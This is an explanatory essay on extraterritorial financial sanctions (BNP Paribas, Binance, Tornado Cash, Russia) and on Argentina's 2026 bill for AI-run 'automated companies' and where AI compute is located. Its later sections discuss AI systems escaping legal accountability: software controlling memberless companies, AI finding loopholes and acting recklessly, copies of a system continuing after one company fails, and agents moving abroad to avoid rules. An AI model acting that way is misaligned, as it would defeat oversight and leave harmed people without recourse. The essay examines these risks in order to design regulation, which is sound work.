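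1. The Khartoum bank takes $1 million from the buyer's account and asks the Geneva bank to pay the seller.
2. The Geneva bank takes $1 million from the Khartoum bank's account and sends an instruction to New York.
3. The New York bank takes $1 million from the Geneva bank's account and adds it to the Singapore bank's account.
4. The Singapore bank adds $1 million to the seller's account.

The third step is dollar clearing. If the Geneva and Singapore banks used different New York banks, the New York banks would settle the payment through an American system such as Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. Banks can clear some dollar payments outside the United States, for example through Hong Kong's system, but they still need American accounts to move dollars in and out of that system.

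An American bank has provided a service to a Sudanese one, although neither the buyer nor the seller has dealt with an American. In 1997 the United States banned exports of services to Sudan, including financial services, without a licence from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). US law also makes it a crime to wilfully cause someone else to break such a ban. The Geneva bank therefore commits a crime if it knowingly gets the New York bank to carry out the third step. Because the banned service takes place in New York, US courts don't have to claim authority over trade between Sudan and Singapore.

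### How BNP Paribas hid the payments

American banks screen payment messages for the names of sanctioned countries, companies and people, and block any matches. BNP Paribas got past these filters by leaving the names out. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A.* (2014) contains the facts the bank admitted when it pleaded guilty. Until 2004, the bank's written policy was never to name Sudanese parties in messages to American banks.

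After the 1997 sanctions, BNP's Geneva subsidiary became the main European correspondent for nearly all of Sudan's large banks. By 2006 it managed letters of credit for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who proves that the goods have shipped. One bank owned by the Sudanese government kept about half of the country's foreign currency assets at the subsidiary.

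The subsidiary also used banks from third countries, which its staff called satellite banks. In the example, the Khartoum bank would first transfer its $1 million to a satellite bank's account inside BNP Geneva. No American bank could see this transfer, because it was only an entry in BNP's own books. A day or two later, the satellite bank would send $1 million through New York to Singapore in its own name. The delay made the two transfers harder to connect.

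In August 2005 a BNP Paribas compliance officer in Geneva identified nine Arab banks that cleared dollars there only for Sudanese banks, and warned colleagues that BNP was getting around the US embargo. Compliance staff took their concerns to senior executives the next month, but one executive dismissed the concerns and asked that nobody take minutes.

BNP also tried something like jurisdiction shopping within New York. After American regulators criticised the controls at its New York branch in 2004, it moved the sanctioned countries' payments to an unrelated American bank. A law firm had suggested that US penalties might not apply to BNP if none of its American staff took part. The firm also pointed out that the other bank would have to block such payments, but BNP hid the sanctioned parties' names, so the bank had no reason to block them.

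By July 2006 lawyers had corrected the advice, and BNP had told all its branches that US sanctions applied to dollar payments. Over the next year it still moved about $6.4 billion for Sudanese clients. It did not decide to stop until June 2007, a month after OFAC officials raised the matter with its New York executives.

The Sudanese payments were the largest part of the case, but others continued for longer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* also lists $1.7 billion in payments for Cuban clients, up to early 2010, and more than $650 million for clients tied to Iran, up to 2012. One of the Iranian clients was registered in Dubai, although BNP's own files showed that an Iranian energy group wholly owned it.

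### The fine and the suspension

BNP agreed in June 2014 to plead guilty and pay $8.97 billion. It forfeited $8.83 billion, the full amount it had admitted moving illegally, and paid a $140 million fine. The fine was twice BNP's gain, which implies a gain of $70 million.

$$\frac{\$8{,}973.6\ \text{million}}{\$70\ \text{million}} \approx 128$$

A bank that expected to pay 128 times its gain would break the rules only if it thought the chance of getting caught was below 1 in 128. The two sides agreed on the $70 million figure for sentencing, and it may leave out the value of keeping Sudanese clients for other business. But even if the true gain was several times larger, the scheme was not worth the risk.

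New York State's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Services, also suspended part of BNP's dollar clearing for a year from January 2015. BNP said this mainly affected its oil, gas and commodity finance business. Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches* also reports a two-year ban on clearing dollars for unaffiliated banks in New York and London. Reuters (2014) called the suspension "untested and severe" and the first of its kind for a global bank. The regulator could not bring criminal charges, but Browning (2014), in *Regulator Benjamin Lawsky Is the Man Banks Fear Most*, argued that BNP had been wrong to worry more about the Treasury and the Justice Department than about the regulator.

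Banks had good reason to fear a suspension from dollar clearing more than a fine. BNP could pay $9 billion once and carry on, but a bank that finances world trade would quickly lose clients if it couldn't deliver dollars. FOW's *BNP ban casts doubt over US clearing franchise* called the risk of losing the US clearing business a major long-term concern for BNP, even though the fine got more press attention.

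The suspension was fairly mild in practice. Fortune (2014) reported that the authorities delayed it for six months so that clients could make other arrangements, and BNP planned to clear the affected payments through another bank. Most of the fear therefore came from what the regulator could do to the next bank it penalized.

Christian Noyer, the governor of the Bank of France, said the payments had broken no French or European rules. President François Hollande raised the case with President Barack Obama, who declined to interfere in a prosecution.

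### Iran, Total and INSTEX

A French company that sold machines to Iran in euros, through a French bank, would not commit BNP's offence, because no American bank would take part. Secondary sanctions close this gap. They are penalties on foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, even where the dealing has no other link to the sanctioning state. The United States can bar the French company from American banks and customers, which forces it to choose between Iran and the United States. (FATCA's 30 per cent tax put foreign banks in a similar position.)

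In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the US from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and announced that US sanctions would return within 180 days. The EU still supported the agreement, and that August it updated its 1996 blocking statute to forbid European companies from complying with the sanctions.

The large European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total had a contract to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field. Eight days after Trump's announcement, it said it would withdraw unless the United States exempted it. American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of Total's financing, American investors held more than 30 per cent of its shares, and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian contract.

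The blocking statute was also hard to enforce, because a company could claim to be ending a contract for commercial reasons or give no reason at all. Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary cancelled its contracts with the Iranian bank Melli in 2018, when the group earned about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could normally cancel a contract without explanation, but had to prove another motive if the evidence suggested that it was obeying US sanctions. The court also told national judges to consider how much the company would lose by keeping the contract.

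France, Germany and Britain created a payment channel called INSTEX in January 2019 to avoid sending money between Europe and Iran. Suppose a German firm sells €100,000 of medicine to an Iranian hospital, while a French firm buys €100,000 of pistachios from an Iranian exporter. The French firm pays the German one in euros, and the hospital pays the exporter in rials. This settles both trades without any money crossing the Iranian border.

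The scheme works only if trade is roughly balanced. Iran's main export was oil, which European refiners no longer dared to buy, so Europe's imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019. INSTEX completed its first transaction, a sale of medical goods, in March 2020. It never completed a second, and its shareholders closed it in 2023, blaming Iranian obstruction. INSTEX hardly challenged the United States, since it was limited to humanitarian goods that US sanctions already allowed.

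### Why a few places control so many payments

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gives the best-known explanation of this power. Banks gain most from holding accounts where many other banks already hold them, so each new member makes the largest centres more attractive. Firms built these networks to save money, but in doing so they routed most connections through a few hubs.

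A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, partly because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The state can also cut others off from the hub, as New York threatened to do to BNP. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. The United States has since tried to use its position in advanced chips and cloud computing in a similar way.

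A state can exploit a hub only if it has the laws and agencies to do so. SWIFT is based in Europe, but it disconnected many Iranian banks in November 2018 against the EU's wishes because the United States had threatened it with sanctions.

BNP's case fits the chokepoint half of Farrell and Newman's theory better than the surveillance half. Billions of dollars passed through American banks in New York for years, and the banks noticed nothing wrong because the payment messages were false. The evidence came later from BNP's own emails and records, which it handed over because it needed to keep its place in New York. Farrell and Newman also expect states to look for ways around hubs that others use against them, so the power these hubs give may weaken with use.

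### An exchange with no headquarters

Binance came closer than any other large financial firm to having no home country. Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian citizen, launched the cryptocurrency exchange in 2017. Molly White, a writer critical of the industry, recounts that it moved from China to Japan during a Chinese crackdown that year, and then to Malta after Japanese regulators warned it. In 2020 Malta announced that Binance had no licence there either. From then on, the company claimed to have no headquarters. A commissioner of the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, wrote that Zhao considered the headquarters to be wherever he was, and that by this logic no country had jurisdiction.

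Zhao directly or indirectly owned all of Binance's companies. One in the Cayman Islands held its trademarks and web addresses. One in Ireland owned at least 24 others that provided services in different countries and held the licences. A second Irish company owned at least 43 more, including some that ran the technology and signed contracts. The CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) found that Binance designed this "maze of corporate entities" to hide who controlled the platform and where it was. Binance did not admit this finding, but it promised not to deny it in public.

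Binance operated without a headquarters, but it needed American customers. People use an exchange because they can quickly find someone to trade with, which depends on firms that trade in very large volumes, and many of those firms were American. Binance announced in June 2019 that it would no longer serve Americans, but about a fifth of its customers were still in the United States the following January.

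Binance's controls were easy to get round. From September 2019, customers with American internet addresses could get past a pop-up window by clicking to say they were not American. The company's website had a guide to hiding one's location. Staff helped its largest American clients open new accounts with new documents, often in the name of a foreign company. Garland says in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks* that an internal report placed 16 per cent of registered users in the United States, and that the next month's report relabelled them "UNKWN".

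Binance's software matched buyers with sellers regardless of where they lived. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* reports more than $898 million of trades between Americans and people in Iran from 2018 to 2022. US courts had a stronger claim over Binance than over BNP because Binance had American customers, whereas the only American party in BNP's case was a bank that cleared the payment.

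### Dollars, customers and the founder

American pressure first reached Binance through its access to dollars. In January 2023 Binance announced that the New York bank Signature would stop handling individuals' transfers of less than $100,000. Fortune (2023) reported in February that Binance was suspending dollar bank transfers, which Binance said would affect only 0.01 per cent of its monthly users. A week later, New York's financial regulator ordered the company Paxos to stop issuing Binance's stablecoin, a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar (Fortune, 2023).

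These measures reduced Binance's business but did not threaten its existence. Its customers could trade with cryptocurrencies or with stablecoins from other issuers, so it did not depend on New York the way BNP did.

The CFTC sued Binance and Zhao in March 2023, and in November both pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion and, according to the law firm Reed Smith, promised the Treasury that it would leave the United States completely and accept a monitor for five years. Zhao resigned as chief executive. He lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty in person and later served four months in prison. If he had refused, he would have risked arrest in many other countries, and banks and regulators would probably have avoided his company.

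In 2019 Zhao told colleagues that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", and financially he may have been right. The Justice Department calculated that Binance had made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users by October 2022. The $4.3 billion penalty was less than three times that profit, although settlements with other agencies may have added to the total. On these figures, Binance could have expected to profit from ignoring US law if it had put the chance of punishment below about 37 per cent. For BNP, the equivalent threshold was less than 1 per cent. Serving Americans had also helped Binance grow, and it kept the size it had reached.

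In October 2025 President Trump pardoned Zhao. Weiss (2025) reported that the White House press secretary blamed his prosecution on the previous administration's "war on cryptocurrency". Bloomberg Law's *Binance Founder Zhao Wins Trump Pardon in Latest Clemency* (2025) notes that Binance had helped a Trump family venture launch its own stablecoin. The pardon did not cancel Binance's plea or its agreements with the government, but it showed that a founder with political friends could later escape part of the punishment.

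It is still unclear how far Binance has changed. The Wall Street Journal's *Justice department probes Iran’s use of Binance to evade sanctions* reported in March 2026 that Binance's investigators had flagged $1.7 billion moving from Chinese clients to digital wallets that Iran used to finance armed groups, and that the company then suspended the investigators. Binance denies dealing directly with anyone under sanctions or dismissing staff for raising concerns, and puts the amount that reached wallets linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards at $24 million. Later in the year, The Straits Times' *US Justice Department scrutinises Binance compliance with 2023 settlement deal* reported that officials were reviewing whether Binance had kept to the agreement. They had not accused the company of a breach, but they could revive the old charges if they find one.

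Binance did eventually accept a home. In December 2025 Abu Dhabi's financial regulator licensed three of its companies to run the global exchange.

### Tornado Cash

US authorities could charge Binance's founder and fine the company, but courts had less to act on with Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool and receives a secret code. The user can later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving they know a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. Programs on the Ethereum network carry out every step. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main programs, so nobody could alter them or switch them off.

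OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. Six users sued, funded by the exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law allows OFAC to block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges reasoned that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025.

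This limit was real but narrow, because Congress could give OFAC power over such programs and the ruling did not protect the people who wrote them. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges.

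While they lasted, the sanctions also made the service less useful. The code-sharing site GitHub removed the developers' accounts, and Circle, which issues a dollar stablecoin, froze tokens held in the pools. Anders Brownworth and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024) that transaction volume and the variety of users fell immediately and stayed lower. The programs kept running, and anyone willing to ignore the sanctions could still use them.

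### Russia and payments outside the dollar

Russia is the largest test of whether a country can manage without the New York banks that clear dollar payments. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and had SWIFT disconnect its main banks. Russia moved much of its trade into yuan and roubles and imported Western goods through countries such as Turkey, Kyrgyzstan and the United Arab Emirates.

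In December 2023 the United States threatened secondary sanctions against foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Many Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, even in yuan. They could make those payments without dollar clearing in New York, but they needed it for the rest of their business. Russian importers paid higher fees to use small banks and middlemen, which had less to lose.

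Cryptocurrency provided another way around US sanctions. OFAC sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three years. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web addresses and servers, and Tether, the issuer of the most widely used dollar stablecoin, froze about $28 million in its wallets. Former customers soon moved to a successor, Grinex, which traded a stablecoin tied to the rouble that no American-friendly issuer could freeze. OFAC sanctioned Grinex in August.

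Alternatives to dollar clearing are growing from a small base. China's cross-border payment system, CIPS, handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024. That is about $0.1 trillion per working day, compared with about $1.8 trillion per day for CHIPS, the main private clearing system for dollars in New York. mBridge, a newer platform that lets central banks and commercial banks exchange digital currencies directly, had processed about $55 billion in total by the start of 2026, according to the Atlantic Council. In April 2025 the dollar was still on one side of 89 per cent of the world's currency trades.

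A country under sanctions can therefore pay for much of its trade without dollars if it accepts higher costs. This option is much less useful to an international bank or company, because its other customers still want dollars.

### Reaching the payments

BNP moved sanctioned payments to Geneva, to satellite banks and to another bank's New York office, with the names removed, but its dollars still cleared in New York. Binance's most valuable traders were still in the United States even as it moved its companies and its supposed headquarters from country to country. Total was also unwilling to lose the US market.

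US prosecutors could reach BNP through its American branch, and Binance through its American customers and a founder who chose to appear in court. They did not need permission from France or the United Arab Emirates. China, Japan and Malta had all acted against Binance before 2021, but the company had either moved elsewhere or stopped claiming to be based there. In the Tornado Cash case, US authorities could reach the developers and the companies around the programs, but not the programs themselves.

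BNP's Sudanese business lasted about ten years, from 1997 until June 2007, and its Iranian payments continued until 2012. Binance let customers trade without identifying themselves for nearly five years, from 2017 to May 2022. Total announced its conditional withdrawal from Iran after eight days. US authorities did not have to uncover Total's business there because it operated openly, and BNP's penalty had already shown how much a company could lose by defying the United States.

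## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

Binance claimed to have no headquarters, but US prosecutors could still charge its founder. A company run by software might leave them nobody to charge. Unlike an AI system, a company is a legal person. In articles from 2014 and 2015, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that US law already lets anyone put a company under the lasting control of software. In 2026 Argentina's government proposed a type of company designed for such control.

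### Bayern's company without members

Bayern started from the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of company. Its owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like in a contract called the operating agreement.

Suppose a founder has written a program that runs a chain of vending machines, a business Bayern used as an example. She then takes four steps:

1. She registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
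2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever the program decides.
3. She transfers the vending machines, the computers and the rights to the program to the company.
4. She resigns as a member, which leaves the company with no members at all.

If the company survives the fourth step, the operating agreement still binds it to follow the program. When the program orders chocolate, the company owes the supplier money. The program can therefore use a legal person's rights without becoming a legal person itself. These include the rights to own property, hire a lawyer and spend money on political campaigns (LoPucki, 2018, *Algorithmic Entities*). The program could also have the company found more companies and put other programs in charge of them.

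The fourth step is the weakest. Under many states' laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, because the statutes don't list it among the rules that members can't change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected that reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Bayern also suggested having two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member, but a court might well refuse to recognize this arrangement.

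The founder can avoid the dispute by remaining a member and never interfering. The program still makes every decision, but the authorities can find a human owner.

### Dispersion, mobility and detection

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, saw Bayern's result as a danger. He calls a company with no human controller an algorithmic entity, and expects such companies to do best in crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to punish. He blames charter competition for making them hard to regulate. He expects that competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all", because companies can choose their regulator and would rather have none. A government that tried to keep software out of companies would face three problems, which he calls dispersion, mobility and detection.

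Dispersion means that software can use many types of company in many places, so closing one to it leaves the others open. LoPucki argues that software can lawfully have sole control of most types of company in most countries. The argument is more convincing for LLCs than for ordinary companies. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, Germany requires a human managing director for its standard private company, and Delaware requires the directors of its corporations to be human. These rules have gaps, because a Delaware corporation's charter can give the board's powers to someone else, and a human director anywhere can approve whatever the software proposes. But the rules still leave a person whom a court can question, fine or disqualify.

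A company can escape a ban by registering somewhere else. In the United States this often takes only paperwork, and other states customarily let the law of the new home state decide who may run the company. EU law gives companies a similar freedom. In the *Centros* case of 1999, a Danish couple had registered a company in Britain, where it did no business, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule. The EU's highest court held that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's Danish branch for that reason.

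A single American state or EU member would therefore struggle to keep algorithmic entities out. But Congress could set one rule for all the states, and a country outside such a union can decide more freely which foreign companies to recognise. Under section 7874, the United States already taxes some companies registered abroad as if they were American. LoPucki's claim that charter competition makes regulation "virtually impossible for any government" is therefore too strong. He shows that Congress has chosen not to stop the competition among the states, but not that it is unable to.

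A registrar who doesn't know who controls a company can't tell whether any person does. LoPucki wrote that most American states sell anonymous companies. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most small companies to name their human owners and controllers to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so LoPucki's description is largely accurate again.

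Banks are a better check than the registries. An American bank generally has to identify a human who controls a company before it opens an account. A company with no such person would have to lie, find someone to pose as its manager, or do without a bank account.

LoPucki's 2018 evidence that software could support itself was weak. He cited programs that had beaten champions at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go, and proposals for automated bike rental and online gambling, but winning a game doesn't show that a program can run a business. Experts cited by CNA in July 2026 still thought AI agents could not make fully autonomous business decisions. Software has improved quickly since 2018, so this limit may not last.

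### What the Argentine draft allows

President Javier Milei's government sent the Senate a bill for a new general companies law at the end of May 2026. The 277-article bill would replace a law from 1972. Most of it concerns ordinary companies, with changes such as electronic signatures, remote meetings and more freedom for owners to write their own rules.

The draft defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and doesn't need employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reports that such a company would have to state in its bylaws that it is automated and include the word "Automated" in its name. Under article 14, the company would be liable with its own assets for any damage its systems caused to others.

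In the Financial Times, Milei described "non-human corporations" in which AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". The draft's definition is narrower, since a company that needs no staff for its ordinary operation can still have human shareholders and directors. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, told CNA that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

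Accounts of the draft disagree about whether it required any humans. Corporate lawyers told CNA that a human administrator would have to oversee the company. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires, whose analysis appears in iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, concluded that the text allowed boards made up of AI agents. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes human shareholders as optional but says a human would answer for the company's debts, which doesn't match El Cronista's report of article 14. The government later offered to add a responsible human, which suggests that the original text did not clearly require one.

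The draft was stricter about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups run through programs on a blockchain, with members who hold digital tokens instead of shares. A DAO would have to appoint at least one human as its legal representative and identify its token holders. A government spokesperson told CNA that DAOs that preferred anonymity could continue to operate outside the law, but without its legal benefits. The disclosure requirements would therefore only affect DAOs that wanted legal recognition.

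### Charter competition for AI companies

The government openly wants to attract companies from abroad. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, compares it to Ireland's success in attracting firms with valuable intellectual property, according to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria que habilita que haya empresas manejadas*. The draft would also let companies settle their internal disputes under foreign law. osna.fm's *Argentina Plans Legal Framework for Humanless AI Companies* reports that Sturzenegger told a German newspaper he hoped Europe would keep its current cautious stance, which would leave Argentina with fewer competitors.

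An Argentine official told elDiarioAR that Wyoming, Vermont and the Marshall Islands had set precedents for the bill. Wyoming's 2021 law let a DAO register as an LLC managed by an algorithm, provided that someone could still update the underlying programs. The Marshall Islands passed a DAO law in 2022. Both laws were mainly for blockchain projects, whereas Argentina's automated company could be any business that AI agents can run.

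The comparison with Ireland is weak. Apple's Irish companies saved it billions of dollars in tax and could sell throughout the EU, but registering an automated company in Argentina would bring neither advantage by itself. The government told CNA in July that no companies or investments were yet tied to the bill, though one corporate lawyer had received more than a dozen inquiries from entrepreneurs. Lan Xuezhao, an investor in AI start-ups, said their founders worried most about computing power, chips and energy, and that the bill alone was unlikely to make Argentina an AI hub.

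Some American states have instead passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws probably don't affect Bayern's method, because the legal person in his example is the LLC. Under Argentina's draft, too, the company has the rights and debts, and the software only runs it. To keep software from running companies, a state has to regulate who may control them. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do this by barring AI systems from serving as directors or managers.

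### Who pays for the damage

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that companies run by AI would be less accountable. Milei replied on 18 June in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). According to Milei's summary, Harari argued that AI is good at finding loopholes and may act recklessly because nobody can send it to prison. Harari also compared such companies to the Dutch East India Company, which burned down Jayakarta, where Jakarta now stands.

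Milei replied that greater risks make legal personhood more useful, because it identifies the assets that a victim can claim. He would rather have a company to sue than "no protection at all". He also saw a contradiction in Harari's argument that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, since bankruptcy would be its death. If so, Milei argued, the AI has more to lose than a human executive and should be more careful. As for the Dutch company, its power to wage war and govern territory came from the state, and an Argentine company would have no such power.

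The reply about assets holds only if the company has enough of them to cover the damage it causes. Suppose an automated company has $100,000. It can make a deal that earns its owners $50,000, which they withdraw immediately, but that has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage to other people.

$$\text{Expected damage: } 0.10 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

$$\text{Expected loss to the company: } 0.10 \times \$100{,}000 = \$10{,}000$$

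The deal does twice as much harm as good, but it pays the owners well, because the company can't lose more than it has. Any company with limited liability has this problem. In an ordinary company, a manager who knowingly approved the deal might also face a lawsuit or prison. No one would face that risk if software made the decision and no human had to supervise it.

Milei's comparison also leaves out the person who set the software running. Without the new law, a victim might be able to sue that person. If the law moves the software into a company and limits claims to the company's assets, the victim can sue the company but may no longer be able to sue a person who has more money. According to El Cronista, the draft relies less on a company's nominal capital to protect creditors and more on its real assets and on the responsibility of those who act in its name. This makes the draft particularly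 weak for automated companies, where software does most of the acting.

Both sides are guessing about whether an AI would fear bankruptcy. The Buenos Aires researchers warn that current methods can't guarantee that an AI system will always follow its goals or rules. They add that several copies of a system can run at once. If one copy's company fails, another copy can carry on in a new company, so bankruptcy need not be like death for the system.

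### The promise of a responsible human

Senators raised similar doubts. At a hearing on 11 August, Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, said the bill's main purpose was to let business owners "answer for nothing" (La Nación's *Senado*). The head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit defended the bill, saying it would give his office direct access to company records and help it trace companies, as the FATF demands. That access helps only if the records name the people who really control the companies, and El Litoral's *El Senado retomó el debate por la reforma integral de la Ley* notes that these people are difficult to identify, which is LoPucki's detection problem. The bill would also stop public registries from adding their own restrictions, and El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reports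 that officials from two provinces objected to losing powers.

Later in August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. El Cronista reports that Sturzenegger agreed and helped write the change, which is meant to stop people from using a program or the company's own assets to avoid responsibility.

How well the bill protects victims will depend on its exact wording. El Cronista describes the responsible party as an identifiable human, but El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that it could be a human or a legal person, such as another company. If a company is enough, the founder of an automated company could appoint a second company with few assets, leaving victims no better off. The rule would also need to state what the responsible party owes, because someone who must pay when the company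 can't gives victims much more protection than someone who only has to receive court letters. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title.

The Senate bill has not become law. Congress's ordinary session ended on 30 November, and after that the executive decides what Congress may debate (Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying*). The government's list for December has eleven items, including the 2027 budget and an electoral reform, but not the companies bill (Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026)). Unless the government adds the bill, Congress cannot debate it until 2027.

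### Rules for the firms that deal with AI

Other countries could regulate automated companies through their suppliers, whatever rules Argentina chooses. An automated company needs customers, computing power and a way to receive payments, and many of the firms that provide computing and payment services are outside Argentina. A government could require AI agents that do business on their own to register, with a named person responsible for them and a minimum amount of capital. It could then bar compute providers and payment firms in its territory from dealing with unregistered agents. A company that moved its registration from Argentina to the Marshall Islands would still need the same suppliers. FATCA put similar pressure on foreign banks, which needed American payments.

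A capital requirement would also change the choice in the earlier example. The company gains $50,000 from the deal and has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything it owns, so the deal stops paying when

$$0.10 \times \text{capital} > \$50{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad \text{capital} > \$500{,}000$$

Compulsory insurance could do the same job if the insurer charged more for riskier software.

Registration also requires a way to tell one AI agent from another, which is difficult because AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge. If a thousand instances of one model are trading and one commits fraud, it is unclear which of them should answer for it, or whether they count as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity through which AI systems would own property, make contracts and face lawsuits. A court would then need to know only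 which A-corp an instance was acting for, and could take the damages from that A-corp's property. The law professor Yonathan Arbel suggested a simpler option for Argentina, telling CNA that the bill could require AI agents to have a digital ID.

An A-corp does little by itself to stop AI systems from moving between countries, because a dishonest operator can choose not to use one. It becomes useful if banks, compute providers and customers refuse to deal with AI agents without one. Honest operators would then have a reason to register even in a country that didn't require it, much as a company that wants dollar payments has to satisfy American banks.

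Under these rules, suppliers would have to detect AI agents instead of the registry. A payment firm may not be able to tell an AI agent from an ordinary small company, especially if a human has lent it a name and a passport. But it sees its customers' transactions, which a registrar doesn't, and it can lose its licence if it ignores obvious signs. Agents that accept only cryptocurrency would be harder to reach, though they would still need computers to run on.

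The capital requirement would also be hard to set. An amount large enough to cover a serious fraud or an attack on a hospital's computers would shut out the vending machine business, which is unlikely to do much damage. A small amount would be enough for that business but would hardly deter a company that could earn millions from one reckless deal. The government would have to vary the amount with the risk, but it has little experience of the harm these companies can cause.

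## Where AI workloads can run

An AI agent that no country has registered still needs a computer to run on. Its operator can send the weights abroad over the internet, but the destination must already have enough accelerators, and someone there must agree to run the model on them. This leaves the operator far fewer countries to choose from than a firm has when deciding where to register.

### The census of cloud regions

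Many developers rent accelerators from compute providers, which sell computing power by cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres in one place. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) counted the regions of nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud).

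Researchers counted 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suitable for training a model. The other nine could only run trained models. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the United States had 26 of the 132, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

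These figures show where accelerators are available, but not how many there are. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the method, explains that providers publish only the types of chip in each region. A region with a hundred chips therefore counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. The census also leaves out the clusters that governments and AI companies keep for themselves.

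Computing power is more concentrated than the number of regions suggests. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found about 75 per cent of the computing power in its data set in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The data set covers only a small part of the world's AI computing, so the shares are rough.

The locations available for AI workloads are changing slowly. Six large providers increased their number of cloud regions by 7 per cent in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026). Mexico and Indonesia each gained two regions, and the providers plan several in Saudi Arabia. The World Bank estimates that high-income countries had 77 per cent of the capacity in shared commercial data centres in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent.

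### Three layers of control

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three ways a country can have power over AI computing: the data centre is on its territory, the company that owns the data centre is based there, or the company that supplied the accelerators is based there. Suppose Alder runs a customer service model at an Amazon data centre in Germany and wants to avoid a new German rule.

| Where Alder runs the model | Territory | Provider | Chip maker |
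|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Germany, with Nvidia chips | Germany | US | US |
| Amazon in Brazil, with Nvidia chips | Brazil | US | US |
| OVHcloud in France, with Nvidia chips | France | France | US |
| Alibaba in Malaysia, with Nvidia chips | Malaysia | China | US |
| Huawei in China, with Huawei chips | China | China | China |

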